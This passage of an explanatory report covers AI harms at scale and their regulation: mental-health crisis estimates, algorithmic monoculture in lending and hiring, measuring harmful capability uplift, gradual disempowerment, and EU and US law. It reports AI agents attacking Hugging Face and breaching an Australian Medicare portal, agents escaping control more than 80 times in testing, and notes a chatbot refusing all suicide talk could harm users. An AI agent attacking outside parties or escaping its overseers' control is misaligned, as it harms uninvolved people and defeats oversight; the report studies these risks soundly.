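The 1.2 million is also an uncertain count of people in distress. If 800,000 users a week really discussed such plans, a detector that found 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 6 in every 10,000 other users would still flag about 1.2 million people, 720,000 correctly and about 480,000 wrongly. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of weekly users and of heightened emotional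 attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 per cent. One person can appear in several categories, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

With this many users, even a very small effect matters. If the model's replies made things worse for one in 10,000 of the 1.2 million, they would harm 120 people a week. A trial would need about 20 million people for a week to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one such case, and researchers could not tell it from a crisis that would have happened anyway. If the replies helped one in 1,000, they would help 1,200 people a week, so a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all could also do harm.

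Because such conversations are rare, OpenAI tests its models on difficult examples. An automated grader judged that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 per cent. The remaining 9 per cent can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to make the model fail. How the model should behave is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who rated its responses to mental health conversations agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

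### Ten lenders with one model

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of the people who would repay a loan. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant who would repay is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If they share one model, they all reject the same 10 per cent.

If 100,000 creditworthy people in a city each apply to the same ten lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 10% of them, the lenders make 100,000 wrong rejections in total. Practically everyone still gets a loan from someone if the lenders' errors are independent, but if the lenders share a model, they all reject the same 10,000 people, who get no loan at all. A regulator who audited the lenders one at a time would find the same error rate in both cases.

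This can happen even if the lenders' models aren't identical. If every model misreads the records of the 2 per cent of applicants who have lived abroad, but the models' other errors are independent, each lender can still have an error rate of 10 per cent while 2,000 people get no loan from anyone.

Independent errors have a drawback too. If each lender wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the people who can't repay, such a person applying to ten lenders has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one loan when the lenders' errors are independent, compared with 10 per cent when they share a model.

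Researchers call reliance on the same or similar algorithms *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with planting a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two competing firms that could screen applicants with their own methods or with a more accurate shared algorithm. They found that the firms' decisions could be worse overall when both used the shared algorithm. One reason is that a good applicant whom the algorithm underrates no longer gets an independent assessment from the other firm.

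The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for each position either recommended them or did not. The researchers counted applicants who were not recommended as rejected, because recruiters were unlikely to consider them further.

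Ten per cent of people who applied for four positions received no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied for ten. On average, the models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications. If each decision had been independent, with that same rejection rate, about 3 per cent of people would have been rejected for all four positions and 0.02 per cent for all ten.

Sharing a vendor probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because applicants who differ in ability would also tend to fail or succeed repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which fictitious applicants to 108 large American firms were rejected by every firm about as often as chance would predict. But the experimenters designed those applicants to be about equally appealing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the vendor from real differences between people.

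The researchers also ran the game results of 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only for positions connected to their earlier applications, they needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent. If the decisions had been independent, they would have needed ten.

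Racial disparities in individual positions also did not show up in the vendor's overall figures. Across all positions, its models recommended Black applicants 90 per cent as often as White applicants, and American regulators treat a ratio below 80 per cent as a warning sign. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found that 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications had gone to positions that fell below that level.

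Employers that choose different vendors may still face correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but the more accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different developers.

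Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. The figure would have been 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen independently, and 75 per cent if they had all used the same model. Some of the excluded applicants may not have suited any of the jobs, so not every exclusion was necessarily a mistake.

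Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the worry about exclusion. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 people apply to 90 firms with one job each, ten end up without a job whether the firms share one ranking or each use their own, because a firm that loses its first choice moves down its list. Kim and colleagues even found that successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because people with several offers could choose between them.

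This reply works better for jobs than for loans, since a lender can approve everyone who meets a fixed standard. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with a fixed standard, more people succeed when firms use separate algorithms. Even if one round of hiring rejects the same number of people whether firms share an algorithm or use separate ones, the same people could still be rejected in every round.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of exploration more seriously. If a good option has an unlucky start, everyone who relies on a shared record may abandon it, while groups with separate records might still discover its value. They prove that in a simple model, over a long enough period, groups with separate records identify the better of two options more often than groups that share one. In their hiring simulations, a shared system that pooled all the separate groups' initial information chose better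 candidates than either separate systems or a shared system without that pooling, though they doubt that firms could easily build one.

AI agents can also act alike because they see the same screen. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) describes an experiment with 15 AI borrowers from three model families. When all 15 saw their options in the same order, the market's total debt moved towards whichever action came first. No market had a liquidation, so the experiment shows a shared tendency, not a financial crisis. A regulator who checked only whether the borrowers used different models would have missed this tendency.

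### What a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm

Someone planning an attack may be delighted with a model that helps. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore propose measuring *harmful capability uplift*, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what search engines and other existing tools already allow. With $H$ and $T$ again standing for people's performance without and with the system, the uplift ratio is

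$$U=\frac{T}{H}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. Vaccaro and colleagues would also test the model alone, in case people just pass on its output.

The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead. A model that raises the success rate from 1 to 5 per cent has a ratio of 5, while one that raises it from 40 to 80 per cent has a ratio of only 2 but adds ten times as many successes. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small study, an infinite ratio could be due to chance. If ten unaided people each have a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them succeeds.

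They also collected results from earlier studies.

| Task | Sample | Model, where named | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a biological attack | 15 teams | | 0.94, not significant |
| Research tasks related to biological threats | 100 people | | 1.15, not significant |
| Draft a plan to acquire a biological weapon | Not published | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1, significant |
| The same kind of task in a later study | Not published | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5, not significant |
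| | | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5, significant |

Anthropic's two studies gave different ratios for the same model, so with a threshold of 2, it would have counted as dangerous in one and acceptable in the other. A statistically non-significant result from a small study is also weak evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend studies large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be dangerous.

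Researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so they use written plans or harmless tasks that need similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that these substitutes should explain at least a quarter of the variation in performance on related tasks, which could leave three-quarters unexplained. They also propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores for minor updates, because trials with people are slow, and running a new trial when the prediction crosses a threshold. However, a formula based on older models may miss an ability that first appears in a new one.

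The danger to society also depends on how many people would try to cause harm. Suppose 80 of a model's 800 million users want to cause a mass-casualty attack, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.08 to 0.4. A survey of the other users would not reveal the problem, because they could all have good reason to be happy with the model.

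People outside a system can also be harmed when no user intends it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that had not agreed to be part of their test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days in July. California has since sued OpenAI.

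In June, an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the breach had been more serious, the people affected would have gone about three months without being warned. An uplift trial would not have predicted either incident, because it measures what people can do when they are trying to cause harm.

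### Slow loss of human influence

Most of these harms involve an identifiable error or attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of society through many decisions that each seem sensible, even if no AI system rebels.

Their argument begins with why economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems need them, for example as workers and taxpayers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP.

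If AI does most of this work more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers or close human oversight will lose business to those that don't. Wages then make up a smaller share of the economy, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this loss of influence would eventually become permanent, and could lead to human extinction if people could no longer secure what they need to live.

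If an economy grows tenfold while the share of income paid as wages falls from 60 to 10 per cent, total wages rise by two-thirds. Workers are richer but have much less say over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. If the economy grows only fivefold with the same fall in wage share, total wages fall by a sixth. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

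In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account leaves out most of what people do when technology threatens their society, such as forming movements, fighting over laws and changing their minds. In the scenarios Jedlička criticises, every feedback loop makes the danger worse. People also respond to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the greatest disruption could come from conflict over powerful AI before it arrives.

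Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would notice and resist, and they argue that pressure in one part of society weakens resistance in the others. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Resistance has to come early enough, because a strike is powerful only while a company needs its workers. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but violent conflict over AI would also be dangerous.

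Slow adoption would leave more time to respond to these risks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind its invention. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures are a reason for caution in medicine but are less likely to delay a company that wants to automate its marketing.

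The argument is hard to test because it concerns a future in which most of its conditions have changed together. One relevant measure is labour's share of American income, which has stayed close to 60 per cent for over a century. A large and lasting fall would support part of the argument, but it would not establish the political part, since a government could tax AI profits, share them widely and still answer to voters.

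### Limiting models or strengthening society

Developers respond to large-scale harm mainly by setting *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels are examples. Vaccaro and colleagues note that OpenAI promises to track whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, while Anthropic asks whether it would "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. The companies use different tasks and scoring methods, so an outsider can't easily tell whether two models have crossed the same line.

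The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, decide in advance what risk they will accept, and report serious incidents. It names four that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Such limits are most useful when the danger comes from one powerful model, but they can have drawbacks. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) describes how US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models in June 2026. Officials cited a risk of cyberattacks but gave no clear standard of evidence, and later lifted the restrictions.

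Another response is *resilience*, the ability of institutions to withstand harm and recover from it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls it the most neglected defence against AI risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* presents it as an alternative to restricting what companies may release.

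Suppose hackers make ten serious attempts on hospitals each year and one succeeds. A new model doubles the number of attempts, so two succeed. If its developer's safeguards prevent half of the extra attempts, the expected number of successes falls to 1.5. If hospitals instead halve the share of attempts that succeed, it falls to one. Better hospital security also works against attackers who use a different model, including one whose developer has set no threshold.

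| Risk | What limits on a model can do | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rare crises among many users | Improve its replies in difficult conversations | Expand crisis services |
| Correlated rejections | Little, since each model may pass its own tests | Keep a second route that uses a different method |
| Harmful uplift | Refuse dangerous requests or delay release | Fix software faults faster and screen orders for dangerous materials |
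| Loss of human influence | Little, since no single model causes it | Share AI profits and protect citizens' political power |

Resilience helps when a hospital can restore its files from a backup, but it can't replace prevention when the harm can't be undone, as in a pandemic. Prevention will still sometimes fail, and Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies neglect what should happen next. Mengesha draws on nuclear safety and pandemic planning to propose that organisations commit in advance to shared procedures and have a permanent forum for coordinating their response. The Australian government might have learned of the Medicare breach within days if it had agreed on such a procedure with OpenAI.

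Mengesha argues that resilience is neglected because one organisation pays for it while many benefit. If a hospital spends £1 million on defences that save it £600,000 and save neighbouring hospitals £900,000, the spending is worthwhile for the region but not for the hospital. Someone else therefore has to share the cost or require the spending. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* finds a similar imbalance in the wider debate, with detailed plans for building and aligning advanced AI but few for preparing society to absorb it.

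### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Domino and Weedon object that warnings from AI companies' leaders about loss of control and extinction have dominated the debate. They also argue that companies' lists of risks treat danger as a technical property of models, which gives the companies' own experts the job of managing it. As a result, they say, less attention goes to people's rights, who is responsible for harm and what those responsible owe the people affected.

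They support this with the coverage of two events, the suspension of Anthropic's models and the attack on Hugging Face. They say the coverage of both focused on what the models could do instead of on the people and institutions around them. Two examples can illustrate a pattern without showing that present harms would have received more attention if nobody had mentioned catastrophe. Overall attention to AI could also grow, which would benefit work on both present harms and catastrophic risks.

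One reply is that present harms and future catastrophes are connected. Jedlička summarises an argument by Atoosa Kasirzadeh that manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights could accumulate until society is too weak to withstand a shock. If so, people who work on present harms are also helping to prevent a catastrophe. But the argument doesn't cover a sudden disaster, such as an engineered pandemic in a healthy society. It could also lead people to treat present harms as important only because of what they might cause later, when a person whom ten lenders have wrongly rejected deserves a remedy even if no catastrophe would follow.

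Money and expert time are limited, so the two causes sometimes compete. An engineer who spends a year isolating AI agents can't spend that year on fairer lending. Other work serves both causes. Domino and Weedon note that the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack excluded governance from its scope. If governance had been included, investigators could have asked who approved the test and what OpenAI owed the company its agents attacked, and the answers might also have helped prevent a worse attack.

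## What the law requires

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, leaving a court to decide whether the company broke the law. Like most AI law, the lawsuit is about danger, and few laws require developers to show that a system benefits anyone.

### Medicines have to work

Medicines are the best-known exception. In 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people, Congress required American manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 it also began to require "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that the drug worked. Regulators then reviewed the drugs introduced under the old rule, and by 1984 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these for years, and many patients had presumably been satisfied. European regulators also refuse to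 approve a medicine if its maker has not shown that it works.

Requiring trials delays useful products as well as useless ones. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year, with little improvement in how well they worked. The number was already falling before 1962, so the law may not explain the whole drop.

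A benefit test is also harder to design for AI, because a drug company runs trials for a few stated uses, while a chatbot has thousands. Nobody expects a games company to prove that its game improves lives, since players can judge that for themselves. The case for a test is much stronger when the buyer isn't the person affected, as with software for welfare benefits, because the claimant can't choose another supplier.

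European law requires the maker of a tumour classifier sold as a medical device to present clinical evidence that the classifier's benefits outweigh its risks. It places no equivalent duty on a company selling software that refuses people housing benefit.

### What the AI Act asks of a benefits office

Under Article 1, the purpose of the EU's AI Act is to improve the internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. The Act doesn't define "human-centric". One of its recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain a law but create no duties) describes AI as a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being, but the binding articles are mostly about risk.

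The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and puts most of its duties on *high-risk* uses, such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and the safety components of some products. If the benefits office were in the EU, its system would be high-risk too, because it decides who gets public assistance.

Article 9 requires the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, to manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must also add controls for risks it can't eliminate, test the system against thresholds chosen in advance, and reassess the risks as data from real use arrive.

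This is close to how safety engineers work, but the Act sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. It requires that risk to be "acceptable", and for most stand-alone systems the provider makes that judgement and checks its own compliance. Article 15 comes closest to a test of usefulness, since it requires an appropriate level of accuracy. A benefits system could meet that requirement and still leave hundreds of eligible people without their money.

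Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers need to be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits office, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, though a court could decide that a caseworker with two minutes per file lacks support. The Act also doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers reduce errors, and they often fail to reduce them.

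Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on *fundamental rights* before first using a high-risk system. The benefits office would have to describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the office will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints

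The office then notifies the regulator. The European Commission's *Recital 96* says deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, so the office may write the whole assessment without meeting a claimant. The assessment doesn't have to list any benefits, though the voluntary ISO/IEC guidance on impact assessments covers them.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* shows how limited the duty is. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. An ordinary private employer that screens applicants with AI is exempt, even though hiring is a high-risk use. If 156 such employers used the same vendor, none would have to ask how many people all of them might reject.

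### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed in June 2026 to postpone them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the main deadline.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
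|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring or benefits software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The new ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers products built to generate such images. A provider also breaks the law if its system lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A general image generator can therefore be illegal even if its maker did not intend it to produce them.

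According to the amendment's preamble, the delay was due to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up their enforcement systems. The standards matter because a provider that follows an official European standard can normally presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without one, the provider has to work out for itself what an "appropriate level of accuracy" means. In September 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still working on the standards.

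The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who reported this in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She objects that a single standard has to work for healthcare, policing and education, and that too few organisations are qualified to do the required outside assessments. Moving the deadline solves neither problem. A company that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it in December 2027. Raposo adds that uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers and money to cope with it.

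These complaints concern unclear duties more than excessive ones, and clearer standards would resolve many of them without weakening the law. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli also points out that the standards are voluntary, because a provider can show compliance in other ways. On that view, the lack of national enforcement bodies was a better reason for delay than the lack of standards.

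AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* makes the opposite criticism, that the EU weakened important safeguards before they had begun to apply. If the benefits office wrongly refuses 100 people a month, it would wrongly refuse 1,600 during the 16-month postponement. Those people still have rights under data protection and discrimination law, but during that time neither the assessment required of the office under Article 27 nor the risk management required of its supplier under Article 9 is mandatory.

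The delay may also leave some systems exempt after it ends. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in 2027 can now qualify. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, even if their design doesn't change.

### The Los Angeles verdict

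The AI Act is meant to prevent harm before a system reaches people, whereas liability law makes a company pay for harm afterwards. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube, and that this was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, who had used the platforms since childhood. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for $4.2 million of the total.

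A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P\times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ the size of that harm. Suppose that switching off autoplay would cost $2 per teenage user in lost revenue and convenience, and would spare one teenager in 20,000 a harm valued at $100,000. The precaution is worth $5 per user, so leaving autoplay on is negligent. Juries don't normally do this sum, but it shows how benefits can enter a negligence case: as a reason for not taking a precaution.

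KGM's lawyers also had to get past Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. They based the case on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than particular posts. Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the claim go to trial. In a ruling quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, she reasoned that a company can be liable for a feature that keeps someone watching, even if what they watch is also harmful.

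In early June, Kuhl rejected the companies' requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. Meta appealed on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed six days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Other courts don't have to follow a jury's verdict, so the appeals will matter more to future cases than the $6 million.

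Causation is a weak point. The companies argued that other trauma in KGM's life explained her condition. The jury only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, not necessarily the main one. Population studies can't settle such a case, because the small average effects of feed ranking on well-being could mean either almost no harm to anyone or severe harm to a few people.

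The Los Angeles Times article *Is social media addiction real?* (2026) describes another defence, which Meta used in a separate case brought by several states. Meta's lawyers argued that the main psychiatric manual does not recognise social media addiction. This argument matters for a claim that a platform addicts people, but less for KGM's injuries, which included the recognised diagnoses of depression and body dysmorphic disorder.

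Companies have been changing their products without waiting for the appeals. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that in August Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook and to pay up to $18 billion in settlements with nearly every US state and territory. In New Mexico, a judge found that Meta had created a *public nuisance*, a harm to rights that the whole community shares, and compared its platforms to a polluting factory. Mint's *Trouble mounts for Meta* reports that he ordered $567 million in payments, monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications, among other measures. Meta said it would appeal.

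### Does design liability threaten speech?

Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), argues that design and content can't be separated. Infinite scroll would addict nobody if every video on Instagram showed paint drying, so he concludes that the harm must come from the content, which Section 230 protects. He adds that almost any website could face a similar lawsuit, because every forum and search engine decides how to arrange what people post. Small forums, unlike Meta, can't afford a trial lasting several weeks.

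Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* reverses the thought experiment. The platform keeps the harmful posts but makes people tap a button to see each one, and it removes autoplay and notifications. Fewer people would probably be harmed. Both thought experiments are plausible because the harm can depend on the content and the design together. Researchers could test the second by randomly switching off autoplay and notifications for some users, which would give better evidence than either thought experiment.

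Platformer would allow liability for features that a company can change without changing what people say, such as notifications after midnight. It would protect most choices about which legal posts to recommend. This is a workable compromise on speech, but it leaves out the ranking formula, which influences what people see more than autoplay does. A court could make a platform stop sending late notifications, but the platform could still rank posts by predicted replies.

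Masnick's point about encryption is the most persuasive. New Mexico used Meta's decision to encrypt Messenger as evidence against the company, because encryption also hides the messages of people who abuse children. Platformer agrees that this is alarming. Encryption protects a great many people who never appear in court, and nor do the isolated gay teenagers or patients with rare diseases who find each other through the same platforms. A trial examines the plaintiff's injury in detail but considers the benefits to everyone else only as an argument for the defence, if at all.

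He also expects companies to stop recording their doubts, because employees' written warnings became damaging evidence in both trials. Article 9 would reduce the temptation to do so, because it requires companies to assess risks and keep the results.

### Europe's new product liability rules

KGM had to prove that the companies were careless, but someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove this under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

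Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files.

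An injured person would struggle to find a fault inside a neural network, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown is likely but cannot prove because the case is too technically complex.

Breaking a mandatory safety rule creates the same presumption if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the AI Act's postponement delays the provider's duty to manage risks under Article 9 until December 2027. Until then, someone injured by such a system can't rely on a breach of that duty when claiming compensation.

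The directive still has two important gaps. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a claimant who wrongly loses housing benefit, or a borrower rejected by ten lenders, has to rely on other laws. It also excludes information itself, such as the text of an e-book. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a court may have to decide whether the answer is information or evidence of defective software, a question much like the American dispute over content and design.

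### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that unsafe testing of AI agents is a public nuisance. It says the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses.

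In its complaint, California says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT's conversations.

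IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has yet ruled on the allegations. California wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total up to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could instead count violations by, for example, the number of people misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could cost far more.

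The nuisance claim requires the court to compare the danger of OpenAI's conduct with its social value, so the company can argue that its research is useful. California argues that unsafe testing has too little value to justify the risk. European regulators might find it harder to act against such testing, because Article 2 of the AI Act excludes testing before a system goes on the market, unless it takes place in real-world conditions.

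California also has a law specifically for large AI developers. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required them to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, Fortune (2026) reports. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its plan within weeks. Making promises binding is a good way to deal with empty ones, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, since the law leaves most of a plan's content to them.

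### Companion chatbots and access before release

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When an operator knows that a user is a child, its chatbot has to suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue.

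China's internet regulator went further in draft rules for human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and for a person to take over when a user threatened suicide. It also barred companies from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human contact a design goal. That last rule is unusual because it regulates a company's aims as well as its product's behaviour. It could be hard to enforce against a company that maximises the time users spend without recording addiction as a goal.

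An inspector can easily check whether a break reminder appears. But neither the Californian law nor the Chinese draft requires companies to show that reminders reduce dependence, so a company could comply fully without helping any lonely users.

US federal policy has concentrated on danger from the most capable models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to them up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that month the government also imposed export controls that made Anthropic suspend its newest models, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

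Early access could let officials find a dangerous ability before criminals do. But according to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework. A drug company can read the rules it has to meet and challenge a refusal. Without published criteria, an AI developer can't tell what counts as safe enough, and the public can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company.
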